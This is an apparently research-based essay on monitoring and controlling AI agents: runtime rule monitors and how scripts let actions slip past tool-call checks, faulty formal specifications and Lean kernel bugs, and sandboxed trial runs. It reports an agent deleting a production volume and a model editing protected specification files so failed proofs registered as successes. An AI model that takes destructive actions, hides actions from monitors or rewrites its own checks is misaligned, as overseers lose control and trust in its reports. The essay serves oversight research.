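Adding a deadline to a requirement that something eventually happen makes it a safety property. If a refund is due within 24 hours, the requirement is violated as soon as 24 hours pass without one. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) uses deadlines of one or two events. When its main agent hands over to a greeting agent, the next event must be a greeting, and the one after that must be a return to the main agent. All ten runs with a strong model followed such rules, but some runs broke them when a much smaller model controlled two of the three agents.

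Detecting a missed deadline is easier than preventing one. Schneider points out that a monitor can't stop time from passing, so stopping a program doesn't keep it from missing a deadline. Li and colleagues treat the end of the run as the deadline and judge any open obligations then. By then there is no action left to block, and somebody has to send the refund. A monitor that could send the refund itself would enforce more, but it would need the authority to move money.

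Information flow is difficult for another reason. Whether an email reveals a salary file depends on whether the email would have changed if the salaries had been different, and a monitor observes only the run that took place. Schneider concludes that no monitor of this kind can prevent all leaks without also blocking some harmless actions. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending any message after reading a file. That ban prevents leaks as long as the monitor recognises every way of sending a message, but it also blocks harmless messages.

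### One rule on a short trajectory

In the PocketOS case, an agent deleted a volume that held production data. A rule against this could be:

*Never delete a volume that serves production unless the user has already approved deleting that volume.*

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about sequences of events. With □ for "at every step", ∧ for "and", → for "implies" and ◇⁻ for "at some earlier step", the rule becomes:

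```
□ ( delete(v) ∧ production(v) → ◇⁻ approve(v) )
```

Palumbo and colleagues write their rules in Datalog, a language that originated in database querying. In Datalog style, the same rule takes two lines:

```
Approved(a, v) :- UserApproval(e, v), Before(e, a).
Deny(a) :- DeleteVolume(a, v), ServesProduction(v), not Approved(a, v).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". The first line means that action *a* has approval for volume *v* if the user approved deleting *v* in some event *e* before *a*. The second means that the monitor denies *a* if *a* would delete *v*, *v* serves production and *a* has no approval for *v*.

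Suppose an account has two volumes, v1 with scratch data for staging and v2 with production data. The table shows the results of applying the rule to a short trajectory twice, first with the fact that v2 serves production and then without it.

| Step | Event | Verdict with the fact | Verdict without the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads a settings file | Allow: not a deletion | Allow: not a deletion |
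| 2 | Agent proposes deleting v1 | Allow: v1 doesn't serve production | Allow: v1 doesn't serve production |
| 3 | Agent proposes deleting v2 | Deny: production volume, no approval | Allow: the production data is gone |
| 4 | User approves deleting v2 | No verdict needed; the approval enters the history | Too late |
| 5 | Agent proposes deleting v2 again | Allow: the user has approved it | Nothing left to delete |

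At step 3, the rule and the proposed action are the same in both columns, but the verdicts differ because of one fact that is in neither the rule nor the text of the action. Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so a volume that nobody has classified counts as not serving production. A cautious author would reverse the rule and deny every unapproved deletion unless the volume is on a list of disposable ones. A missing entry would then cause a needless refusal at step 2 instead of data loss at step 3, though a wrong entry could still cause data loss.

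The monitor therefore needs a trustworthy source for this fact. The agent is a poor one, as the PocketOS case showed, and so is the volume's name, which was the same in staging and production. A better source would be the hosting provider's record of which running services use the volume, provided the agent can't edit that record.

Most real rules depend on outside information in this way. Zheng and colleagues found that 73.6% of the requirements they could connect to something observable in the system needed information from outside the rule's own text, such as which command runs "the test suite".

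The rule also lets approvals last forever. To avoid the stale approvals that Bhadane and colleagues describe, the rule's author would have to add a condition that cancels an approval when the volume's use changes.

### What enforcement guarantees

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action never runs if the rules deny it, provided that every relevant action passes through their monitor before taking effect and that the monitor receives accurate facts. Schneider also requires that the agent be unable to tamper with the monitor. The guarantee does not depend on the model, which may be confused, careless or under an attacker's control.

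The guarantee covers only the rules as written. It doesn't ensure that the agent does useful work, because an agent that does nothing violates no safety property.

### At the tool call or in the operating system

AgentSpec, VIGIL and FORGE all check actions mainly at the tool call, where an action's meaning is clearest because the call usually names the operation and its target. But a tool call can also start a script, whose own actions never appear as tool calls. Li and colleagues found that VIGIL missed a violation for this reason. The policy required an integrity check between archiving a file and deleting the original. The agent ran a script that did both without the check, and the monitor received only one event, for running the script.

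ActPlane checks actions in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs have to go through to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. If an agent hides a Git commit inside a script, the kernel still has to start Git, so the rule still applies. ActPlane also tracks information flow in the kernel. A process that reads a labelled file gets the label and passes it on to whatever it writes or starts.

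However, kernel events show less about what an action does. ActPlane can match the server a program connects to, but not the request it sends. In the PocketOS case, it could have blocked all contact between the agent and the hosting provider, but it couldn't have distinguished the deletion from a harmless request. A rule that matches the Git command by name also misses a custom program that does the same job.

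Where to put the check therefore depends on what the agent does. For an agent that acts mainly through outside services, a check at the tool call or the service's own interface is more informative. An agent that can run arbitrary programs on a machine also needs a check in the operating system.

### How well the monitors performed

The four monitors described so far mostly enforce rules that someone prepares from existing policies. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) instead uses a language model to derive a new specification from each user's instruction. The table gives the main result for each system, but the tests differ too much to rank the systems.

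| System | Test | Violations | Effect on legitimate work | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues | Requests for risky code; household-robot tasks | Flagged 333 of 364 risky programs | Success on safe robot tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | Milliseconds |
| VIGIL, Li and colleagues | 152 recorded runs | Flagged 69 of 72 runs with violations | Flagged 8 of 80 acceptable runs | 0.27 s to check; 4.38 s including translation of the policy |
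| FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues | Office, banking and travel tasks, with and without prompt injections | Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9% | Success without attacks fell from 83.7% to 62.5% | Average run rose from 5.9 s to 7.7 s |
| ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues | 361 workplace safety tasks | Prevented 78 of 106 unsafe outcomes | Intervened in 16% of tasks that were safe without it | 1.9% on agent work, up to 8.4% on a heavy software build |
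| RefineAct, Batole and colleagues | 144 emulated tasks | Tasks with a safety failure fell from 77% to 39% | Helpfulness rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3 | 20.1 s per task, or 60% |

The AgentSpec result comes from 750 requests for risky code. The agent refused many of them and tried to run 422 programs. The table leaves out two categories in which the programs did not contain the fault. Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about 83% of the flags were correct, even in a test made up of risky requests. They had also written the rules from descriptions of the same risks. The agent refused every request to delete sensitive files, so the coding test gives no evidence about the kind of action that harmed PocketOS.

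Li and colleagues tested AgentSpec on the same 152 runs as VIGIL, where it caught only 34 of the 72 violations. Many of the violations depended on earlier events, but AgentSpec evaluates one pending action at a time. On another benchmark, where a single call usually revealed the violation, AgentSpec caught almost as many as VIGIL (290 compared with 298).

VIGIL's false alarm rate of 10% would be a burden in ordinary use. If one run in a hundred broke a rule, only about one alarm in eleven would point to an actual violation. The test also used recorded runs, so it can't show whether agents would have completed their tasks after a block.

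FORGE's results show that strict rules about information flow can block ordinary tasks as well as attacks. Palumbo and colleagues ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times under each set of rules, with and without a simple defence that repeats the user's request. The figures here, like those in the table, are from the runs with that defence. A policy that forbids consequential actions once untrusted text has entered the agent's context let through 0.6% of attacks, but the agent completed only 33.2% of the ordinary tasks. The rules in the table, which instead check whether the user asked for the action and where its details came from, let through 0.9% of attacks, and the agent completed 62.5% of the ordinary tasks.

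A much simpler filter, in which a language model picks the tools each task may use, let through 3.1% of attacks and preserved 73.4% of ordinary tasks with the same defence in place. FORGE's better policy blocked 2 percentage points more attacks than this filter but preserved about 11 points fewer ordinary tasks. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if a successful attack does far more harm than an unfinished task.

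Enforcement doesn't always reduce the number of completed tasks. On τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, FORGE raised average success across three models from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline setting and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail. A blocked agent received an explanation and could try again. One of the three models did slightly worse in both settings. Some of the airline gain may be an artefact of the scoring, because the checker for some airline tasks passes any run that leaves the database unchanged, and blocking an action can leave it unchanged. In a separate test, agents had to get a supervisor's approval before querying a drug database. They made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it, and all 15 answers were correct either way.

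Zheng and colleagues ran a second test to see whether monitors catch indirect violations. Of the 114 runs that violated a rule, a third did so directly, a third through a script, and a third by hiding the action behind something that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, while three monitors operating at the tool call detected 34–40%. All the monitors performed about equally on the direct violations. The size of ActPlane's lead therefore depends on how many indirect violations the test included, and agents in ordinary use may produce fewer.

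In the same test, when ActPlane explained which rule the agent had broken and how to comply, the agent complied after 97.7% of detections, compared with 31.4% after a bare refusal. The detection rate was almost the same in both cases. But ActPlane wrongly disrupted 18 of the 76 compliant runs when it gave explanations, and only one when it didn't.

RefineAct's specification lists the steps of the task, what has to be true before each one, and patterns of dangerous input. The monitor approved 51% of the 1,081 actions that agents proposed, approved 21% subject to the user's confirmation, rejected 1% outright, and sent 27% back for revision, mostly because the agent had skipped an earlier step or declared the task finished too soon. The agent found an acceptable revision in 68% of the cases sent back.

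The checks may not account for all of the fall in failures from 77% to 39%. RefineAct used a stronger model to plan each task, and the monitor's feedback directed the agent towards that plan. Batole and colleagues compared RefineAct only with an agent that had neither the plan nor the checks. In these tests, one language model emulated the tools and another scored the results.

RefineAct's refusals are also weaker than FORGE's. If the agent fails to produce an acceptable action in three attempts, it may go ahead with its last proposal. When the monitor does block an action, it enforces a language model's interpretation of the instruction, which may not match what the user meant.

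## How can anyone tell that the specification is right?

When a monitor blocks an action, either the action or the rule may be wrong. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who spent twelve years working mainly on formal methods, describes the same ambiguity in model checkers, which are programs that search a system's possible behaviours for one that breaks its specification. If a model checker finds one, there is a bug in either the system or the specification. When a monitor allows an action, the overseer learns only that the action complies with the rule. If the rule doesn't express what its author meant, the monitor enforces the mistake every time.

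A mathematical proof doesn't remove this difficulty. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, a person or an AI model writes a precise statement and a proof of it, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel shows with certainty only that the proof establishes the formal statement. The kernel can't check whether that statement matches the original problem, which was written in ordinary language.

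With formal checking, people therefore have to judge whether the rules mean what their author intended, rather than whether each action is right. This is often better, because a person can take the time to examine one rule but can't examine thousands of actions. However, one faulty rule can produce wrong verdicts on every action it covers.

### Agreement on every reachable decision

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer security researchers, gives a criterion for a correct translation from ordinary language into formal rules. The source text and the formal policy must lead to the same decision, allow or refuse, in every state that the deployment can reach. If N(s, a) is the decision that the natural-language text implies for action a in state s, and P(s, a) is the decision of the formal policy, then the criterion is:

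```
N(s, a) = P(s, a)   for every reachable state s and every action a
```

Nobody can check directly that the specification is right. Agents combine tools as they go and can visit any web address, so there are too many cases to check. A deeper reason is that N often has no definite value. Suppose a programmer ties the coat shop's rule about return postage for faulty items to a field that the warehouse sets after inspecting each return. A customer then sends back a sound coat that the shop had supplied in the wrong size. The formal policy refuses the postage. The written policy refuses it too only if a wrong size doesn't count as a fault, and the shop may never have decided whether it does.

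A program that compared the text with the policy would first have to interpret the text, and the position paper notes that any automatic way of doing this is itself probabilistic. If a program could interpret the text reliably, it could serve as the monitor, and nobody would need the formal policy.

The paper proposes relaxing the criterion in three ways. Developers could fix the meaning of terms the text depends on, such as which data are sensitive and which websites are trusted. They could also restrict the form of the text and the policy so that the two can be compared more reliably. Finally, they could look for translation methods that limit how far the policy may diverge from the text. The paper presents all three as open research problems. It notes that existing systems typically leave the translation to a language model and don't validate the result.

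### The CLEVER audit

People make translation errors too, and an audit of the CLEVER benchmark shows how often. CLEVER contains 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. A model has to write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the reference. It also has to write a program and prove that it meets the reference specification.

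In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three coding agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, on the whole benchmark. When an agent decided that two specifications were not equivalent, it had to explain whether the reference was wrong, its own version was wrong, or both were reasonable readings of the description. It usually supported a claim of error with a concrete counterexample. The researchers inspected the results from Claude, the strongest of the three, and merged them into one verdict per problem.

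The reference specification was arguably wrong in 80 of the 161 entries. In another 13, the description allowed a valid reading that differed from the reference. Four entries, two of which are also in those counts, were impossible whatever the model wrote. One effectively required a proof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a simple number sequence. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding, but did not search for faults that the audit had missed.

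The table gives the four most common kinds of fault, with an example of each.

| Kind of fault | Specifications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reading of the task | 21 | The specification for an encryption program described decryption |
| "And" in place of "if … then" | 15 | No program could meet a specification about remainders when the divisor was zero |
| Missing parentheses | 12 | A program that should have changed its input could return it unchanged and pass |
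| Missing requirement | 8 | Zeros could pass as positive even numbers in a sum |

In the encryption case, the specification reversed the direction of the shift. If a cipher moves each letter four places forward in the alphabet, "hi" should become "lm", but the reversed specification requires "de". A correct program fails the check, and a program that decrypts instead of encrypting passes it with a valid proof.

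The remainder case shows how small a fault can be. In outline, the intended and actual specifications were:

```
Intended:  p > 0  →  the result is the correct remainder
Actual:    p > 0  ∧  the result is the correct remainder
```

The intended version requires nothing of the program when the divisor p is zero. The actual version requires p to be positive, which the program can't control because p is one of its inputs. Since a specification has to hold for every input, no program could meet this one.

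Of the 80 faulty specifications, 48 misused Lean's notation, as this one did, and 34 misstated the task. Two did both. The notation errors may be less common in other languages, so the overall rate of one in two doesn't transfer to the rules that companies write for agents. A task can be misread in any language, and misreading alone affected 21 of the 161 entries, or 13%. The specifications were also easy to write by the standards of agent oversight, since each covered a single function with no users, accounts or permissions.

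Proving programs correct was a poor way to find the faults. Claude wrote programs with valid proofs that they met the reference specification for 104 entries, but in 34 of these the specification was wrong. It succeeded for 13 of the 17 specifications that were too weak and for 21 of the other 64 faulty entries. This makes sense, because a specification that demands too little is easy to satisfy, while one that contradicts itself obstructs the proof and so draws attention.

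Nobody had made a mistake in the 13 ambiguous entries. In one of them, the reference accepted the right items in any order, while the agents' version required them in their original order. Sosso and colleagues tried to resolve such cases by asking Claude to write a separate specification for every admissible reading. Across 105 entries it produced 290 candidates, of which 15 matched the reference. Among the 80 entries with no fault in the reference or the definitions it used, the number with a match rose only from 61 to 65. An overseer who asks a model to list the possible readings of a policy therefore can't count on the list including the intended one.

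### Rules that nothing can violate or satisfy

Some faulty rules are vacuous, meaning they give the same result whatever the agent does, because either nothing can violate them or nothing can satisfy them.

Suppose a rule written with Lean's natural numbers allows a payment only if the agent's budget minus its total spending, including the new payment, is at least zero. The rule would allow every payment, even though it looks sound, because Lean's natural numbers have no negative values and subtraction stops at zero. With a budget of $500 and total spending of $700, the difference is $0, not −$200. Four of CLEVER's specifications had errors from this kind of arithmetic.

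Missing facts can also make a rule vacuous. If nobody has recorded which volumes the PocketOS rule protects, the monitor never reports a violation, and after a month its log looks the same as that of a working monitor watching a careful agent. A long run without reported violations is therefore good evidence only if the overseer knows that a violation would have raised an alarm.

Rules that nothing can satisfy are easier to notice when a monitor enforces them, because it blocks every action they cover. In a proof they can be just as hard to notice, because anything follows from a contradiction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a mathematical problem from the benchmark CombiBench whose formal version assumed that a number was the smallest period of a sequence. The developers had defined "period" in a way that let Lean easily prove this assumption false. A prover could then derive the conclusion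 from the contradiction without doing any of the mathematics the problem was meant to test.

Comparing two specifications can go wrong in the same way. CLEVER treats specifications P and Q as equivalent if this statement is true:

```
for every program f:  ( P(f, x) for every input x )  ↔  ( Q(f, x) for every input x )
```

The sign ↔ means both sides are true or both are false. If P has even one input on which no program can satisfy it, the left side is false for every program. If Q also has such an input, the right side is false too, and P and Q count as equivalent however different they are. Claude proved two such equivalences during the audit. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing P and Q on each input separately, or requiring a working program for each specification before accepting the comparison.

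The same precaution works for an agent's rules. Before relying on a rule, an overseer can construct one trajectory that should break it and one that should comply, and run the monitor on both. This test exposes a vacuous rule, but it can't show that a rule is right. The reversed cipher specification would pass the test, because some programs satisfy it and others don't.

### Permission in free text

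Even a rule with the right meaning can give a wrong verdict if the monitor can't read the facts it depends on. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) measures how often this happens. In its scheme, an agent's provider deposits money behind a set of promises, such as that the agent will email only the people on a list. A program checks each promise against the record of the agent's tool calls. A user who reports a real violation receives a payment, so the provider can lose money if the program raises a false alarm.

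The scheme covers only promises that a program can check, such as "never send money to account 183509" but not "never send money to people I don't like". On three benchmarks, the checks flagged 451 of the 709 runs that contained a violation (63.6% recall) and 20 of the 298 acceptable runs.

Many misses occurred because the agent's software hadn't recorded the relevant facts in a form that a program could read. Hua and colleagues therefore changed the software for two of the benchmarks, for example by adding a tool that let the agent request and record the user's permission. Recall on the customer-service benchmark rose from 18% to 60%, and overall recall rose to 79.8%. False alarms rose from 20 to 22, a rate of 7.4%.

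Hua and colleagues traced 15 of the 22 false alarms to information, such as a user's permission, that existed only in free text. In one case, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the request. The agent did so, and the check wrongly reported a violation because it compared the address only with the list of permitted recipients, which did not include hers.

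The other 7 false alarms came from ambiguous policy. For example, one promise required the agent to read a document before sharing it. The check applied this literally even when the user had explicitly asked the agent to share the document. Three language models had labelled the run acceptable by majority vote, and it is debatable whether their reading or the check's was better. On the benchmark with this promise, the models' majority label agreed with human annotators on 24 of 30 sampled runs, so some of these false alarms may be errors in the labels.

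The experiment doesn't show that recording permission as structured data would fix the 15 cases, though it seems the obvious remedy. Sixteen of the 22 false alarms came from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark whose software Hua and colleagues left unchanged. Structured records also shift part of the difficulty to creating them, because someone or something has to turn "send it to my wife" into an entry that covers the right address and message.

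### Bugs in the checker

The program that does the checking can also be wrong. In a proof assistant, the most serious fault is a soundness bug, which lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Lean's developers fixed two such bugs in July 2026.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the bug did not affect the recommended way of checking proofs from people who might be dishonest, which uses a separate program called comparator. The second bug did affect comparator. The forum user skybrian quotes an account of it in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean accepted. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a minimal example and reported the bug on 28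 July. The developers pushed a fix one hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

An overseer can guard against such bugs by running the same proof through several kernels written by different people. Disagreements between kernels expose bugs that no single kernel would catch, according to Lean's website, which lists three kernels besides the official one. In July, an up-to-date copy of an independent kernel called nanoda would have rejected the false disproof, because nanoda did not have the bug that Kumar found. But the disproof got past a week-old copy because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developer had already fixed. A third kernel, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because its developers had ported that part of the code.

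In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more bugs that allowed false proofs, all found by the company's internal models. According to Lean's notes for 21 August, nanoda rejected the false proofs based on one of these bugs but accepted the one based on another. The third bug affected only kernels that use Lean's own runtime software. Checking with several kernels is therefore worthwhile, but it protects less where they share code or have the same bug.

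None of this is a reason to doubt established machine-checked proofs. All three August bugs needed a deliberately constructed input, and according to Lean's later notes, they matter for proofs from untrusted sources, not for people checking their own work. Independent kernels have also rechecked Mathlib, Lean's large shared library of mathematics. *Lean4Lean* reports that its kernel can verify the whole library, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* records the same result for a kernel that its author wrote from scratch.

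An AI agent that submits a proof to get an action approved is an untrusted source, so its overseer should check the proof with current versions of more than one kernel. The software around the kernel needs protection as well. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on a bug, since fixed, that let Lean report success without the usual kernel check. In early runs of the CLEVER audit, Kimi K2.5 often edited parts of the file it had been told to leave alone, for instance by rewriting the specification or adding an assumption to the theorem. Some of these edits turned failures into reported successes until the researchers added a program that restored the original text.

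Faulty specifications are a larger practical risk than faulty kernels. A kernel bug produces a plainly wrong result, such as a proof of a false statement, and developers can agree within hours that it needs fixing. CLEVER's specifications had been public since February 2025, and no kernel could have detected a fault in them, because each was a legitimate formal statement.

### Finding faults in the rules

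A computer can help find a faulty rule by searching for counterexamples, which are cases where the rule gives a verdict that nobody wants. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checkers produced 398 findings that a machine could certify, including counterexamples and contradictory assumptions. Some versions contain the same problems, so the count is not an error rate. The checkers also produced more than 4,000 uncertified warnings, some of them false.

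A certified counterexample is strong evidence that a specification is wrong, because anybody can check it, but a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the specification is right. Before the audit of CLEVER, other researchers had applied property-based testing, which generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks a stated property, and it flagged 18 entries. Even if all 18 were among the 80 that the audit later judged faulty, the testing found less than 23% of the faulty entries. Such a search can detect that a rule contradicts itself or fails a known example, but it can't detect that a cipher runs backwards unless somebody has supplied the right answer for a test case.

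The audit's own method found far more. A second author, in this case a model, writes a specification from the same text without seeing the first, and the two are compared. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 did not contribute to the final list of faulty entries, so their results are a partial test of the method. Between them, they flagged the reference as faulty in 77 of the 81 entries on the list (one of which has a faulty helper function) and in 8 of the 80 others, for a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The recall is probably an overestimate, because Claude compiled the list by the same method, and any fault that all three models missed would not be on it. In three cases, a model's specification reproduced the reference's error. For agent policies, an overseer could apply two independently written specifications to logged actions and examine the cases where the verdicts differ.

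Another approach is to translate the formal rules back into plain language and ask their author whether the translation matches what they meant. This lets people who can't read Datalog or Lean help check the rules. The CLEVER audit did not test this approach, so there is no recall figure to compare with the others. A model translating a rule called "encrypt" may describe what the name suggests instead of what the formula requires. Withholding the names and the original text from the translator would reduce this risk. Including results for specific inputs would also help, because "this rule turns 'hi' into 'de'" is harder to misread than a general description.

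Overseers can also keep the rules few and short enough for people to read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that explicit rules let people explain each decision by pointing to a rule, and let software analyse the policy beyond testing it on known attacks. People can also narrow the set of permitted actions without readmitting one that was already forbidden, provided the rules keep their meaning and the monitor works correctly. These arguments are based on how the system is designed, and the paper doesn't measure whether readers of short rules catch more mistakes.

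The available evidence suggests that keeping specifications short does less to prevent errors than one might hope. Each of CLEVER's specifications covered one small function, yet 27 of them had "and" in place of "if … then" or lacked a pair of parentheses. Hua and colleagues built their promises from five simple templates, such as a list of permitted recipients or a cap on each payment. Even with the improved records, checks against these promises missed a fifth of the runs that contained a violation. The misses don't show that people misunderstood the promises, since the records still lacked some of the necessary facts.

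## Can a trial run in a copy show what an action would do?

An overseer can run an action in a copy of the environment and observe its effects, including those that a rule would miss because its author didn't anticipate them. If a clean-up script deletes source code along with the temporary files, the code disappears from the copy but not from the original. The trial is informative only if the copy responds as the original would, and it is safe only if the action's effects stay inside the copy.

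### From dry runs to emulators

The table lists four kinds of trial, starting with the one closest to the real system.

| Kind of trial | What is real | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The tool and the current state; the tool lists its planned changes and makes none of them | The list omits effects that the tool's developers did not include |
| Forked copy | The software and a snapshot of the data | Outside services are missing, and the original may change after the snapshot |
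| Hand-built simulator | Only the rules and data that developers chose to model | The developers left something out or got it wrong |
| Emulator | Only descriptions of the tools; a language model writes the responses | The model writes a response that the real tool would not give |

Many command-line tools offer a dry run, which takes almost no time or compute, but this is less useful for an agent that runs scripts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) gives the example of the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. No general dry-run option lists what that code will change, so the overseer has to run it somewhere to find out.

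Emulators take the least work to set up. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known early example, ToolEmu. A language model read a description of each tool and wrote the response the tool might give, so the researchers could test agents on banking or email tools without building any. Another model then judged whether the agent had caused harm. Human reviewers found that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would also be failures in the real world. This figure measures precision, so it doesn't show how many failures ToolEmu missed. Current models may also imitate tools better than those used in 2023.

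### The fork cycle

To try an action in a forked copy, the overseer's software takes a snapshot, runs the action in the copy, lists what changed, and then either commits the changes to the original or discards them.

Copying a whole disk before every action would be slow, so most systems use copy-on-write. The copy shares each file with the original and stores its own version only when something in the copy modifies that file. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, a filesystem that works this way. It creates a copy in under 350 microseconds, however large the original is, and commits small changes in under a millisecond. When an action deletes a file, BranchFS puts a marker in the copy that hides the file and leaves the original unchanged.

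Work inside a copy can be slow even when making the copy is fast. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, BranchFS slowed some file reads by 93% and added more than two minutes to a 20-second software build. Their own system, YoloFS, read and wrote files at nearly the speed of an ordinary filesystem. At the end of a long programming session, it took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. For file changes, the extra time is no longer a good reason to skip the trial run.

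The harder step is deciding whether to commit. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) uses a simple rule once a command has passed an initial safety check:

```
next state = current state + changes   if the command succeeds
next state = current state             if the command fails
```

This prevents a command that fails halfway from leaving partial changes behind. It doesn't stop a command that completes but does the wrong thing, as the PocketOS deletion did. Somebody has to inspect the changes to catch those commands.

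After each command, YoloFS gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, modified or deleted, and the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes, which only the user can commit.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. In some tasks the agent could have found the effect by reading a short script, while in others a compiled program concealed it. Without YoloFS, the coding agent Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed and undid the damage in 8.

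In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal for a deployment. The trial had shown exactly what the script did, but the agent was wrong about whether anybody wanted the original deleted.

The user could still have rejected those three sets of changes, but the researchers didn't test whether users would. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so each list of changes was short. A person reviewing thousands of changed files would find a deleted folder much harder to spot. The agent with YoloFS succeeded on 99% of 112 routine tasks, which suggests that it seldom undid legitimate work, although each task was a single file operation.

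### What a copy of the files leaves out

Files are only part of a computer's state. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that many agent frameworks undo file edits but not changes to running programs. Suppose an agent working in a copy changes a server's settings file, restarts the server, and then restores the old file. The server still runs with the new settings, so a later test in that copy could pass or fail for reasons that don't apply to the original.

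Saving memory as well as files takes longer. *DeltaBox* puts an ordinary filesystem snapshot at 10 to 100 milliseconds and a virtual machine snapshot at 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds. That delay is acceptable before a risky command, but it adds up when an agent takes hundreds of small steps.

A copy can also block things that the original would allow. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files or of weaknesses that would let them. In 41 of these, a sandbox was a poor fit for the work, for instance because it blocked test suites, software builds or access to a graphics processor. When a command failed in the sandbox, the agent's software often offered to run it again outside. The user then has to decide whether to approve the real run knowing only that the command failed in the copy, without having seen its effects.

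### Effects that leave the copy

Discarding a copy undoes only what happened inside it. The table sorts some common actions accordingly.

| Action | Does the effect stay in the copy? | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete a file | Yes | Discard the copy |
| Write to a database | Yes, if the copy includes the database | Discard the copy |
| Read a password | Only until the agent sends it somewhere | Block the read or the network |
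| Reserve a hotel room | No: the hotel receives a real booking | Cancel it, perhaps for a fee, or imitate the hotel |
| Send an email or transfer money | No | Hold the action until commit, or imitate the recipient |
| Delete a volume at a hosting provider | No | Use the provider's own test copy or deletion delay, if it has one |

The PocketOS deletion belongs in the last row, so even a perfect copy of the developer's files would not have contained its effect. YoloFS covers only the filesystem, and Zhong and colleagues treat other interfaces as a separate problem.

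*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles outside effects by sorting them in advance. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the three reservations immediately because it can cancel them later, though the hotel may charge a fee. It holds the email and returns an acknowledgement to the agent that the message is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email. If everything succeeds, it sends the email.

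In a test of 1,000 emails, Atomix blocked all 500 that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should. This shows the gate works when somebody has labelled emails as irreversible. If a developer labels them as reversible by mistake, Atomix sends them at once. Atomix controls only when an effect may become final. Users who want to check an email's content can attach a separate program.

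Holding actions back also lets an overseer judge them together. *Cordon* (2026) stages all of a task's external effects and validates them as a unit, along with the agent's authority and the origin of the data it used. An overseer can then notice, before either is sent, that two emails that each look acceptable would together disclose something confidential.

Such systems are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back changes.

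A held email also gets no reply. That doesn't matter for a booking confirmation at the end of a task. But if the agent asks a hotel whether a room has step-free access and needs the answer before choosing, the trial stops there unless a programmer writes a fixed reply or a language model invents one. From then on, the trial shows what the agent would do if the hotel gave that answer.

Some organisations avoid imitating anybody by using shadow mode, in which an agent receives real cases but its decisions have no effect. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, ran an agent in this mode at a Vietnamese bank, where it screened new customers for links to money laundering. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. Simulated tests later exposed the cause, a setting that dropped the accents from Vietnamese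 names. The mistakes did not affect the bank's decisions. But shadow mode produces only the agent's answers, so somebody still needs the right ones to compare them with. It also suits single decisions better than long tasks, because the agent's decisions cannot influence what happens next.

### When the original changes during the trial

A trial starts from a snapshot, but the live system keeps changing afterward. Suppose an agent works out in a copy that a shop owes a customer $212. While the overseer reviews the result, an employee pays the refund by hand. The trial was accurate, but committing its result would pay the customer twice. Bhadane and colleagues' stale approvals have the same problem, except that here the approval is based on a whole copied environment.

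Wang and Zheng prevent this by blocking all writes to the original while any copy exists, so no outside change can conflict with a copy's changes. If several copies try different solutions, BranchFS accepts the first one committed and invalidates the rest, because the original has changed since they were made. This suits a programmer's working folder, but not a shop's records, because the shop must keep taking orders while an agent considers a refund.

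Atomix lets work continue and checks for conflicts before it commits. It groups related actions into a transaction, gives each transaction a number that fixes its place in the order, and records every resource that the transaction reads or changes. A transaction T with number e(T) may commit only when:

```
frontier(r) ≥ e(T)   for every resource r that T read or changed
```

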